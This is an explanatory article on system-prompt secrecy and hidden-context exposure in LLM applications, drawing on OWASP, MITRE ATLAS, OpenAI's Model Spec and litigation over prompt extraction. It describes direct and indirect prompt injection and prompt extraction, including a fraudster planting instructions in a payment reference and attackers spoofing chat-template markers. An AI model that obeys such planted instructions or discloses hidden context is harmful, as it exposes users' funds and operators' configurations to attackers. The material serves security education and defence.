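# System prompt secrecy and configuration knowledge in LLM applications

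## What an LLM application hides from its users

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text. Companies turn LLMs into products, such as customer-service assistants and coding tools, largely by writing instructions in ordinary language and placing them before the user's input. These instructions, called the system prompt, set the model's role, rules and limits, and users normally don't see them.

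System prompt secrecy is the practice of keeping the system prompt from users and, in some applications, relying on their not having it. The system prompt is only one part of what applications hide. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a reference page from SecureFlag, a company that trains developers in secure coding, uses the wider term "hidden context". This includes the system prompt, the descriptions of tools the model can call, policy text the application looks up, and any other rules the developer adds to the model's input. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has also widened its entry on the subject from the system prompt to all hidden context.

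Whether hiding this text can protect anything depends a good deal on how it reaches the model in the first place.

### How the input comes together

When a customer types a question about a payment into a bank's chat window, the application combines it with other text before sending it to the model. The input typically starts with the system prompt, followed by a description of each tool the model may call. The application also searches the bank's help pages for relevant passages and adds them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It then appends the earlier messages of the conversation, because the model keeps no memory between requests, and ends with the customer's new message. The application repeats this process for each new message. In an agent (an application in which the model calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task), it also adds the result of each tool call to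 the input for the next step.

Tool descriptions are also part of the prompt, though people tend to think of them as code. Developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models follow the format in Anthropic's *Define tools*. Each tool schema has a name, a detailed plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a formal list of the parameters it expects, sometimes with example inputs. Developers keep the tools and the system prompt separate in their code, but when a request includes tools, Anthropic's interface combines them into a single system prompt. It contains, in order: a statement that the model has tools, formatting instructions, the schemas, the developer's own system prompt, and some tool configuration. The developer's prompt is therefore in the middle of a longer text that the developer did not write in full.

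System prompts can run to thousands of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. They generated the first four levels with a model. Prompts that only set a persona were typically about 100 tokens long. Adding output formats or tools brought the length to about 250, multi-step reasoning for an agent brought it to about 500, and defensive instructions brought it to about 600. For the fifth level, they collected prompts from commercial services. These ran to 4,000 tokens or more and often combined persona, formatting, tools, reasoning steps and safety rules.

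### One sequence of tokens

Programmers usually see the input as a list of messages, each with a role of system, user or assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens before the model receives it, with control tokens marking where each message starts and who wrote it. In one example, the system message asks for replies in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes out a system marker, the pirate instruction, a user marker, the question, and then a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The model continues from there in pirate dialect. If the developer leaves off the last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

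The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Hugging Face describes two chat models built on the same base model that use different markers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also have their own format, in which a conversation opens with a marked system message stating the model's identity, the date and the permitted types of output. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without this format.

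Once the text is one sequence, the model can use any part of it. LLMs are based on the transformer architecture, which, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, lets every token attend to (draw information from) every other token in the input. System prompts depend on this, because an instruction to be brief can shorten a reply only if the model draws on the instruction while writing the reply. The model can also copy, translate or summarise any text it can draw on. Summarising the system prompt is the same operation as summarising an article that the user pasted in.

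OpenAI tells developers that instructions in the developer or system role take precedence over those in the user role. This ranking determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict, but the model can still read and repeat the higher-ranked text. An instruction not to reveal the prompt is just more text in the sequence, which the model may or may not obey. Retrieved documents can be exposed in the same way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that users can get such applications to output database rows or the text of a PDF at length, sometimes simply by asking, even when the developer meant the model only to summarise them.

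None of this means that a model will always produce a perfect copy on request. Models recall details less accurately as the input grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. The application can also withhold part of what the model writes. Li and colleagues express this as

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

where θ is the system prompt, x is the user's query, y is what the user finally observes, and f is whatever the application does to the model's output on the way. In a plain chatbot f does nothing, and the user reads the raw reply. In an agent that operates a phone, f may turn the output into taps and scrolls, and the user never sees the text behind them. So an application may have a model that is perfectly able to recite its prompt and an interface that leaves little room for the recital.

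### A bank assistant with five hidden items

As an example, a hypothetical bank runs a chat assistant that answers questions and moves money between accounts. The assistant's hidden context contains five items.

| Item | What the hidden context contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tone instruction | Be polite and brief | Consistent style |
| Transfer limit | No customer may transfer more than $5,000 a day | Smaller losses from fraud |
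| Refusal rule | Decline any question about another customer | Privacy |
| Transfer-tool schema | A function that moves money, with parameters for source account, destination account and amount | Lets the model request a transfer |
| API key | A password-like code for the bank's payment service | Lets software call that service |

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* illustrates the risk of leakage with a banking chatbot whose prompt states a $5,000 daily limit, with a rule for turning away questions about other users, and with prompts that contain API keys. The model needs the limit and the rule to do its job, but only the software that carries out transfers needs the key. A developer who pastes the key into the prompt does so for convenience or by mistake.

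### Prompt injection

An LLM receives instructions and data in one sequence, so a person who controls any of the data can try to pass it off as instructions, an attack called prompt injection. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, and compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer of the bank who types a message designed to make the assistant drop its refusal rule and discuss someone else's account. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in data the assistant will read, without ever messaging it. A fraudster might send a customer one dollar with instructions to the model in the payment reference. When the customer asks for a list of recent transactions,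 the assistant reads the reference along with everything else, and it is the customer who stands to lose.

In prompt extraction, an attacker interacts with an application to recover its hidden context, whereas injection is an attempt to control the application. The two overlap in practice, since an attacker can use an injection to get the prompt and then use the prompt to write a better injection.

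### What an attacker knows

NIST sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only send queries and look at the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between. NIST wrote the detailed definitions with predictive models in mind, such as image classifiers, so in its gray-box examples the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, or knows both but not the training data. NIST applies the same scale to generative models.

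Prompts fit on the same scale, though they are not among those examples. Configuration knowledge is what an attacker knows of an application's hidden context, whether word for word or in substance. Someone who has the bank assistant's prompt and tool schema, but not the underlying model's weights, is a gray-box attacker, who knows more than a black-box attacker and less than a white-box one.

Users can know very different amounts about an application's configuration. If a bank's assistant refuses to send $5,001 and explains why, the customer learns the transfer limit without seeing any of the prompt. Another person may have the prompt's full text. If the bank uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that person has close to white-box knowledge and can run the same model with the same prompt at home to practice attacks without the bank logging them.

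Li and colleagues describe an attacker with a similar plan, who starts with only the public interface and wants to use the extracted prompt as a "white-box proxy" for the real one. The phrase is slightly confusing next to NIST's scale, since extraction reveals only the prompt and the attacker still has no access to weights, gradients or token probabilities.

NIST also separates an attacker's knowledge from their capabilities. Sending queries is a capability, and extraction turns it into knowledge. Knowledge of a system's defences matters more than its place on the scale suggests, because NIST counts it as part of the white-box picture, under the name of adaptive attacks. A guardrail instruction, a rule in the prompt about what the model should refuse, is a defence written in plain English. Anyone who reads it knows what the bank was worried about and how it tried to prevent it.

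### Undisplayed, confidential and security-critical text

"Hidden" is an unhelpful word here, because it covers at least three conditions that call for different responses.

Much of the system prompt is hidden only because users don't need to see it. For example, a bank's chat interface doesn't show customers the instruction that sets the assistant's tone, though it would do no harm if they read it.

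Some text is confidential, meaning that its owner would count it as a loss if outsiders even read it, usually because the text has commercial value. Li and colleagues call the system prompt a critical piece of intellectual property, since a rival who has it can reproduce much of a service at almost no cost. If the bank had a long, carefully tested set of instructions for handling complaints, it might consider them confidential for the same reason.

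A smaller amount of text is security-critical, meaning that some protection fails once an outsider has it. The API key is a clear example, because anyone who has it may be able to call the payment service directly, without going through the assistant.

The $5,000 limit is harder to classify, and more typical. If the bank's payment system checks every transfer against the limit before any money moves, a customer who learns the figure still can't get around it, and the bank probably prints it in its terms and conditions anyway. If only the sentence in the prompt imposes the limit, anyone who gets the model to ignore it can move more than $5,000. The prompt is the same in both cases, so reading it is not enough to judge how serious a leak would be.

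Even where the prompt alone imposes the limit, keeping the prompt secret may not help enforce it. An attacker can ask for a transfer of $50,000 without having read the rule. Relying on a rule and relying on its secrecy are separate mistakes. Experiments are needed to determine whether knowing the exact wording makes it much easier to persuade the model to ignore the limit or hardly matters.

SecureFlag grades an exposure as informational if the text contains no secrets or security logic, and as critical if it contains credentials or if the application relies on its secrecy to decide who may do what. The transfer tool's schema probably falls between the two. SecureFlag describes a similar case in which an attacker obtains only tool schemas. This leaks no credentials and breaks no rules, but it gives the attacker the names and parameters of real functions to target.

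SecureFlag writes that system prompts are not meant to be confidential, while Li and colleagues treat them as valuable property that attackers steal. The two views are compatible if SecureFlag's statement is read as security advice, because a company can guard its prompt from competitors and still make sure that no safeguard depends on keeping it secret. As a description of what companies want, the statement is too sweeping.

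### Three positions

Developers, security bodies and researchers take roughly three positions on how to handle hidden context. Some say developers should keep it confidential and defend it against extraction. Others say developers should assume attackers know it and design the application so that attackers can do little damage with it. A third group would publish it, arguing that users have an interest in reading the instructions that shape the answers they get.

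The first two are easier to combine than the debate sometimes suggests. The bank can hide its prompt and also build the assistant as though every attacker had a copy. The dispute is over how far the bank can rely on secrecy, which depends on questions of fact. Can a developer keep the text from a determined user at all? How much more often do attacks succeed when the attacker has it? Do defences against extraction work, and how much do they raise expenses or lower the quality of the answers? If secrecy cannot enforce the bank's transfer limit, what can?

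## The case for keeping the configuration confidential

The case for confidentiality depends on what a company expects secrecy to do. The bank might hide its assistant's prompt to keep competitors from copying it, which is a business interest. It might expect attackers who lack the prompt to need more time and more attempts, which makes secrecy an extra layer on top of other defences. Or it might have a protection that works only while no outsider has read the prompt, in which case the application relies on secrecy as a control. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice against treating the prompt as a secret or using it as a security control. A company can follow that advice when it designs its safeguards and still have good reasons to keep the prompt private.

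### Expensive to write, cheap to copy

A bank's staff might spend four months writing and testing a system prompt for handling complaints, even if it is only a few thousand words long. A rival that obtains the prompt can paste it into the same commercial model that afternoon, though it still lacks the bank's tools, help pages and customers.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps *ATLAS* (2026), a list of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry "Extract LLM System Prompt" (AML.T0056), added in October 2023, is the best-known catalogue listing for prompt extraction. Attackers can extract a prompt through prompt injection or find it in a configuration file. The only motive the entry gives is that a prompt can be valuable intellectual property because it can be part of a provider's competitive advantage.

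A company that wants legal protection for a prompt can try trade-secret law. In the US, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't have it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Unlike a patent holder, the owner never has to publish it, and can seek injunctions and sizable damages. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) mentions these advantages in its coverage of a case that tested whether the law covers prompts.

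OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose model answers medical questions for health professionals, brought that case against a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into its service and then prompting the model to reveal its instructions. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quotes a Pathway founder as wanting a copy of the full prompt with its examples. It also calls the system prompt a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset for any AI company", in a passage reproduced by the legal news site JD Supra.

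According to JD Supra, Pathway argued in its June 2025 motion to dismiss that prompting a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, the practice of studying a product to work out how its maker built it. Pathway (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, does not apply to public websites.

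OpenEvidence's case against Pathway ended before the court settled whether a prompt can be a trade secret. Doximity, a telehealth company that OpenEvidence was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then dropped the Pathway suit on October 23, 2025, "without prejudice", which leaves it free to sue again, and planned to press the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, OpenEvidence told another court that it had settled a related suit against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Doximity had asked a judge in September to dismiss the remaining suit, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for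 lawyers, concludes that the Pathway case raised the key issues but left them unanswered for now.

The law firm Troutman (2025), writing about the Doximity suit, asks whether text can still be a trade secret if the model freely outputs it, a question that looks especially awkward for prompt owners. The law requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret, so a company might satisfy a court with terms of use that forbid extraction, checks on who can open an account, and an instruction not to reveal the prompt, even if a skilled user could get past them all. How the attacker got access probably matters too, because someone who signed up under a false identity will find it harder to argue that they used proper means.

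The commercial argument supports secrecy only as a business interest. If a rival copies the bank's complaint instructions, the bank loses some of its lead, but the copying doesn't let any customer move money they couldn't move before.

### Slower and more visible attacks

Secrecy may also have some value against people who want to misuse the assistant rather than copy it. MITRE has a separate entry, "Discover LLM System Information", on attackers who want to learn how an application instructs its model, and warns that they can use this information to understand what the system can do, write malicious prompts and get around its guardrails. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper comparing LLM vulnerabilities with older web vulnerabilities, similarly argues that leaked prompts help attackers bypass security mechanisms and target their attacks better.

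An attacker without the prompt has to learn by trial and error through the bank's service, where the bank can log each attempt. Such a log may help the bank link the probing to a person. The OpenEvidence complaint, for example, lists inputs that the company attributes to Pathway's founder. Someone who already had the prompt would have had no reason to send those inputs.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the bank notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the bank notices is

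p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose an attacker without the prompt succeeds on 2% of attempts and the bank notices 5% of failures. The attacker then gets through about 29% of the time. If having the prompt raised the success rate to 20%, the attacker would get through about 83% of the time. These numbers are invented, and we can only learn from experiments whether a real prompt makes nearly that much difference. The argument also depends on the bank monitoring the assistant. If it doesn't, d is zero, and a patient attacker will eventually get through with or without the prompt.

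Closing an account also does little to stop an attacker who can keep opening new ones. Only the first attacker has to extract the prompt, because they can then share it with others. The bank can reword its prompt after a leak, but much of the substance will stay the same because the assistant still has the same job. MITRE also points out that some attacks are difficult to mitigate because attackers can prepare them offline. A leaked prompt makes it easier to do this preparation, which the bank's logs won't show.

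So the argument that hiding the configuration makes attacks harder supports using secrecy as an extra layer of protection, mainly for applications that someone is monitoring. The bank's payment software still has to check every transfer, even when the configuration is secret.

### Rules that lose value once people know them

Rules meant to detect behaviour work less well when people know exactly what triggers them. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Because the figure is public, people who want to avoid a report split their cash into smaller deposits, which Congress has made a crime. US tax law, by contrast, lets the Internal Revenue Service withhold the standards it uses to choose which tax returns to audit if disclosing them would seriously impair enforcement.

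For example, the bank assistant's hidden context might include an instruction to alert a fraud analyst whenever a customer sends more than $1,500 to a new recipient. A thief who has read the rule can avoid the alert by sending $1,499, even though no software has failed. If payment software enforces a limit, as it can with the $5,000 one, knowing the limit doesn't help a thief exceed it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains a related argument. Detailed policies on withholding dangerous information can themselves contain that information, for example by listing the steps a model must not explain.

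Keeping a threshold secret helps only if crossing it has no visible effect. Suppose the assistant asks for extra identification above some whole-dollar amount up to $5,000. A thief could find that amount in at most 13 tries by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. If the assistant instead alerts an analyst without telling the customer, the thief learns nothing from these tries, and the analyst may notice the odd pattern of transfers.

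Of all the arguments for confidentiality, this one comes closest to justifying secrecy as a control, because a detection rule loses some of its effect when the people it targets know it. But it doesn't justify putting the rule in a prompt. Ordinary fraud software can watch the same transfers without sending the threshold to the model, so no one can extract it from the model. A detection rule needs to be in the prompt only when the model has to apply it, for example to notice that a customer's messages read as though someone else is dictating them. Even then, the bank should treat the rule's secrecy as an extra layer of protection and keep the transfer limit in place for thieves the rule misses.

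### What OpenAI tells its models to keep private

Developers may also want confidentiality simply because the product is theirs and they want to decide what users see of it. OpenAI's Model Spec supports this in the section "Do not reveal privileged information", which has the highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can override it. By default, the model should keep the wording and full details of system and developer messages private, but it can usually share some facts, such as its identity, capabilities and tools. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts of their messages users may see.

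OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual. The agent uses the manual to answer customers' questions but doesn't hand it over, and doesn't reveal that it exists unless company policy allows it. This restriction also covers paraphrases and outlines that would let someone reconstruct the text.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant is told that it can't give refunds or discounts, which store staff must approve, and that it should use empathetic language when explaining this to people who complain. The developer lets it share only the refund rule. If a user asks for the whole system message, the assistant should decline and offer other help. If the user then asks about refunds, it should say that store staff must approve them, without mentioning the instruction to sound empathetic. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the assistant declines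 by saying that it can't reveal its system message, presumably because this confirms that there is one.

OpenAI's default is that a model should neither confirm nor deny having confidential instructions, and should refuse to answer if a user probes for them. For example, suppose a hidden instruction bans the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions include that word. Answering "yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be a lie, so the model should say that it can't help with that.

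Refusing to answer doesn't always protect confidential information, because a user can word a question so that the refusal reveals the answer. OpenAI allows the model to lie in such cases, but only as a last resort. The lie must be strictly necessary to protect information that higher-level instructions explicitly mark as confidential, or the user must clearly be acting in bad faith to trick the model into revealing its instructions.

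OpenAI also limits how far hidden instructions can mislead users. If a developer tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and give the distance in kilometres. However, developers can turn this protection off by explicitly marking their instructions as confidential.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no changes to prompt confidentiality, though both revisions included other small edits.

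OpenAI makes modest claims for confidentiality. It says that keeping some messages confidential can be useful in some settings but that not all of them need to be, and it encourages developers to publish their policies as it does. It also acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. A developer who uses these models therefore gets a trained tendency to keep the prompt private, which may be enough for a business interest or as an extra layer of protection. The Model Spec doesn't suggest relying on that tendency to enforce a transfer limit, and how well refusal instructions hold up under attack has to be measured.

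### Confidentiality as a security goal

Some researchers treat the confidentiality of prompts as a security goal in itself. Security specialists traditionally divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies this division to LLM systems and defines confidentiality as the aim to "prevent unauthorized disclosure of user data, system prompts, proprietary documents, credentials" and other material. On this definition, a leaked prompt is a security failure even if no attack follows. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* likewise matches prompt leakage to CWE-200, the entry for exposure of sensitive information in a standard list of software weaknesses.

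Someone can favor keeping the system prompt confidential without relying on its secrecy as a security control. A bank has a duty to keep its customers' addresses private, but it would be foolish to let anyone who knows a customer's address withdraw money from the account.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* gives the example of a banking chatbot whose hidden instructions cover internal API routes, which roles have access to what, and the rules for actions on accounts. How serious a leak is depends on whether separate software also enforces those rules. The paper recommends access controls that restrict the prompt to authorised users and trusted parts of the system. These would stop an intruder from opening the configuration file, but they can't stop a customer from asking the model for the prompt, because the model has to read it to answer each customer.

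## Why security frameworks say to assume the prompt is known

The advice to assume that attackers have the prompt applies an old principle from military cryptography, where armies had to plan for an enemy who might capture a codebook or bribe a clerk.

### Keys and designs

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that its users must be able to remember the key without writing it down and change it whenever they want. If a cipher meets both requirements, an army can keep its messages private even after the enemy obtains the cipher, because only the key has to stay secret.

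The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the same idea a formal treatment in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He described a cipher as a set of transformations, with the key selecting one of them:

E = T_K(M)

where M is the message, K is the key, and E is the encrypted text that the enemy intercepts. The enemy knows the whole set of transformations and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon called this assumption pessimistic, and therefore safe. He also thought it realistic in the long run, because an enemy will eventually find out how a system works.

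Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the principle to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They called it "open design" and argued that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Outsiders can then review the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

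A key can stay secret because it is short, random and easy to replace. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker trying a trillion per second would need about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find the key. Cryptographers design modern ciphers so that observing them in use barely helps an attacker find the key. If a key does leak, its owner can generate another in a fraction of a second, and people with different keys are unaffected.

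A system's design is hard to keep secret and can be hard to replace. The engineers who build the system know how it works, and so do contractors and former staff. Anyone who uses it can learn something about the design from how it behaves. Replacing the design after a leak may mean rebuilding the product.

In Li and colleagues' formula for an LLM application, the system prompt looks more like the key. The prompt θ is a setting that the developer plugs into a general-purpose model, much as a sender plugs K into a cipher. In other respects, a prompt resembles a design. It is written in ordinary English, and much of it is predictable. Someone who has never seen the bank assistant's prompt could guess that it includes a rule against discussing other customers. Every customer gets the same prompt, and every answer the assistant gives is some evidence about what the prompt contains. By putting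 the API key in the bank's prompt, the developer has stored a key in Kerckhoffs's sense inside the design.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish a system's design. The US National Security Agency keeps some of its encryption algorithms classified, though it presumably builds them to withstand an enemy who has them. The bank can similarly hide its prompt, as long as a leak wouldn't compromise the system's security.

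The comparison with cryptography fails in one respect, though, because a guardrail instruction has no key. A good cipher still protects messages after it is published, as long as the key stays secret. If the instruction "never transfer more than $5,000" stops working once an attacker has read it, the bank can't fix it by publishing a stronger one. Following Kerckhoffs's principle in an LLM application therefore means moving the protection out of the prompt.

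### OWASP's 2025 entry

OWASP applied this reasoning to prompts in LLM07:2025, the System Prompt Leakage entry in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications. The entry advises against treating the prompt as a secret or a security control, and makes the stronger claim that disclosing it "does not present the real risk".

OWASP accepts that reading a prompt that describes what each user role may do could help an outsider. But it says the flaw is that the developer relied on the model to check permissions, which leaves the application without a proper authorisation check even if nobody reads the prompt. Similarly, if the prompt contains a password, the mistake was storing it there.

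OWASP adds that attackers will "almost certainly" be able to work out many of the guardrails by using the application and watching its responses. They could therefore learn much of what the prompt says even if the model never recited any of it.

The entry includes four examples of what a prompt might expose:

- Sensitive functionality, such as credentials or the type of database behind a tool, which could help an attacker choose a suitable SQL injection attack.
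- Internal rules, such as a bank's daily transaction limit or a $10,000 cap on a customer's total loans.
- Filtering criteria, such as a fixed sentence with which the model must refuse requests for information about other users.
- Permissions and roles, such as a statement that administrators can modify any user's record, which could prompt an attacker to try to gain that role.

These differ a lot in seriousness. A leaked database password is harmful in itself. The type of database matters mainly if the tool already has an injection flaw. The refusal sentence is barely hidden, since any customer who asks about someone else's account will see it.

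OWASP recommends that developers keep sensitive data, such as credentials, database names and permission structures, out of the prompt and in systems the model can't directly access. It also advises against relying on the prompt for strict control of the model's behaviour, because prompt injection can defeat that control. Developers should use independent software to inspect the model's output, since even a model trained not to reveal its prompt may sometimes do so. They should also enforce authorisation and privilege separation outside the model, in predictable, auditable software, and give each agent only the privileges its task needs.

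Only the output inspection could make a prompt harder to extract. The other recommendations reduce what an attacker gains from having it.

The entry ends with two attack scenarios. In one, an attacker extracts a prompt that contains credentials for a tool and uses those credentials for other purposes, so the leak causes harm directly. In the other, a prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. An attacker extracts the prompt and then uses prompt injection to bypass these rules, which makes it possible to run code on the company's systems.

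The leak matters less in the code-execution scenario than OWASP suggests. As with the bank's transfer limit, an attacker can try an injection without having read the system prompt. The attack is dangerous because the application can execute code at the model's request and relies on an instruction in the prompt to prevent this. Reading the instruction may improve the attacker's odds, but OWASP doesn't estimate by how much.

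### A contradiction about internal rules

OWASP's text on internal rules is hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry, which tells developers that the prompt is not a secret. Here OWASP warns that the prompt may reveal internal decision-making "that should be kept confidential", such as the transaction limit. It says attackers can use this information to bypass security controls, for instance by making transactions above the limit.

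The two statements can be reconciled by reading OWASP as saying to keep confidential information out of the prompt. That advice works for credentials and database names, which the model doesn't need. It works less well for the bank's $5,000 limit. The bank could remove the limit from the prompt and have its payment software reject larger transfers, but then the assistant couldn't tell customers how much they may send. If the assistant does answer that question, customers learn the limit.

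The harm OWASP describes doesn't follow either. Knowing the limit doesn't let anyone exceed it if payment software checks each transfer. If no software does, the missing check is the real flaw by OWASP's own reasoning. OWASP's general statement is sounder than its example, and developers should probably follow it where the two conflict.

Some internal details do work like passwords, however. SecureFlag describes a support chatbot whose prompt routes customers with the tier code GOLD_42A to a premium agent. An attacker who extracts the prompt can use the code to pose as a premium customer. This works only if the application accepts a tier code that a customer types in, in which case the developer has unintentionally made the code a shared password. If the application instead looks up each customer's tier from their logged-in account, knowing the code doesn't help an attacker.

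### The wider 2026 entry

OWASP published a new edition of the list in early August 2026. It renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure and moved it from seventh place to eighth, as LLM08:2026. The old entry still circulates, partly because OWASP's main page for the list still listed the 2025 edition as the latest for at least a week after the new one came out. Eric (2026) documented the mismatch in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on a Taiwanese site for IT workers.

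Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new name reflects the entry's wider scope, which includes all hidden context. The entry now clearly covers the bank assistant's transfer-tool schema, which the 2025 title seemed to leave out.

OWASP has also widened its definition of exposure. According to *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), the definition includes inferring or reconstructing hidden context without authorisation, as well as extracting it. An attacker who gets the bank's rules in different words, or pieces them together from refusals, has therefore exposed them as much as one who gets an exact copy.

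In a small experiment, Eric gave a Gemma 4 model an invented policy containing a secret code word and three facts: a threshold, a routing code and the name of an archive queue. The policy appeared in one of four positions: the system prompt, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved document or a tool description. For each position, the model received five requests to summarise some public text and also reconstruct the hidden policy. The exact code word appeared in 10 of the 20 replies, but 19 correctly gave at least two of the three facts.

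The gap arose because the model put backslashes before the underscores in the code word in nine replies. An exact-match search missed these, though a human reader would hardly notice the difference. In another 20 runs, Eric asked only for the public summary, and the model never revealed the policy.

Eric had predicted before the experiment that the number of exact matches would differ by at most one between the four positions, but the retrieved document produced four and each of the other positions produced two. Five runs per position on a single model are too few to establish that retrieved text leaks more easily. The experiment does support OWASP's decision to treat all hidden context alike, since labelling text as a system message or a tool description gave it little protection here.

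### Exposure as an amplifier

In the 2026 edition, OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. As Invicti summarises the entry, an attacker who knows an application's behavioural rules can target a prompt injection better, and one who has its tool schemas has more ways to exploit an agent with too much power. Credentials are an exception, because leaking them is itself a disclosure of sensitive information.

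OWASP also drew the ten risks as concentric circles. Eric explains that the outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains amplifiers, and the centre contains the final harms. Attackers work inwards, while defenders are supposed to decide which harms they can least tolerate and work outwards from the centre. Hidden Context Exposure is in the middle ring with excessive agency, improper output handling, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical representations that applications use to search documents). OWASP drew these four with dashed outlines because each can also belong to another ring.

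For the bank, how much harm a known prompt adds depends on the system's other weaknesses. If a fraudster injects an instruction through a payment reference, knowing the transfer tool's exact parameters might help them write one that the model will carry out. But if the payment software asks the customer to confirm every new recipient, the customer can still reject the transfer.

This dependence explains why OWASP rates the risk anywhere from informational to critical. Invicti writes that a critical exposure can lead to remote code execution or large-scale data theft. SecureFlag's description of the critical level also includes privilege escalation in a connected system.

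OWASP tells developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to treat none of it as secret, which is close to Shannon's assumption. Developers can follow this without knowing how likely extraction is, just as a cryptographer doesn't estimate the chance that a spy will steal the cipher's design.

### What eighth place means

OWASP ranked risks in earlier editions by practitioners' judgment, and in 2026 it also used incident data. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%.

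The rankings from the practitioner vote and the incident data sometimes differed sharply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data. The two rankings agreed on sensitive information disclosure.

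Neither Invicti nor Infosecurity Magazine gives separate vote and incident results for Hidden Context Exposure, and its final place doesn't reveal them. A simple average of ranks can't be how OWASP combined the two sources. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data, would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

while sensitive information disclosure, apparently second in both, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must have combined something more detailed than ranks, such as vote totals, or adjusted the result by judgment. Either way, nobody can work backwards from eighth place to the number of incidents.

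The entry's drop from seventh to eighth is also weak evidence that the risk has shrunk. Unbounded consumption and misinformation overtook it, while improper output handling fell below it. Meiri (2026) writes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that hidden context exposure has gained prominence, which is a fair description of the entry's scope but not of its rank. Meiri works for Akamai, which will soon offer customers a detector for this kind of probing.

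Incident records may undercount prompt leaks. OWASP's 2025 entry links to several public collections of leaked system prompts. People who post prompts there have little reason to also report them to a vulnerability database, particularly if the vendor doesn't regard the leak as a flaw. If a leaked prompt helped someone carry out a worse attack, the record may list only that attack.

### The prompt as reconnaissance

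*Discover LLM System Information* (AML.T0069), an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, covers three kinds of information that an attacker may look for: the full system prompt, characters with a special meaning to the model, and keywords that indicate what functions the model has. A narrower entry, *System Prompt* (AML.T0069.002), covers the prompt alone.

The special characters are a useful addition because they are not part of the developer's instructions. They include the markers that separate system messages from user messages. An attacker who knows a model's markers may try to include them in a message so that the model treats part of the attacker's text as the developer's. For open-weight models, these markers are public even if the developer hides the prompt.

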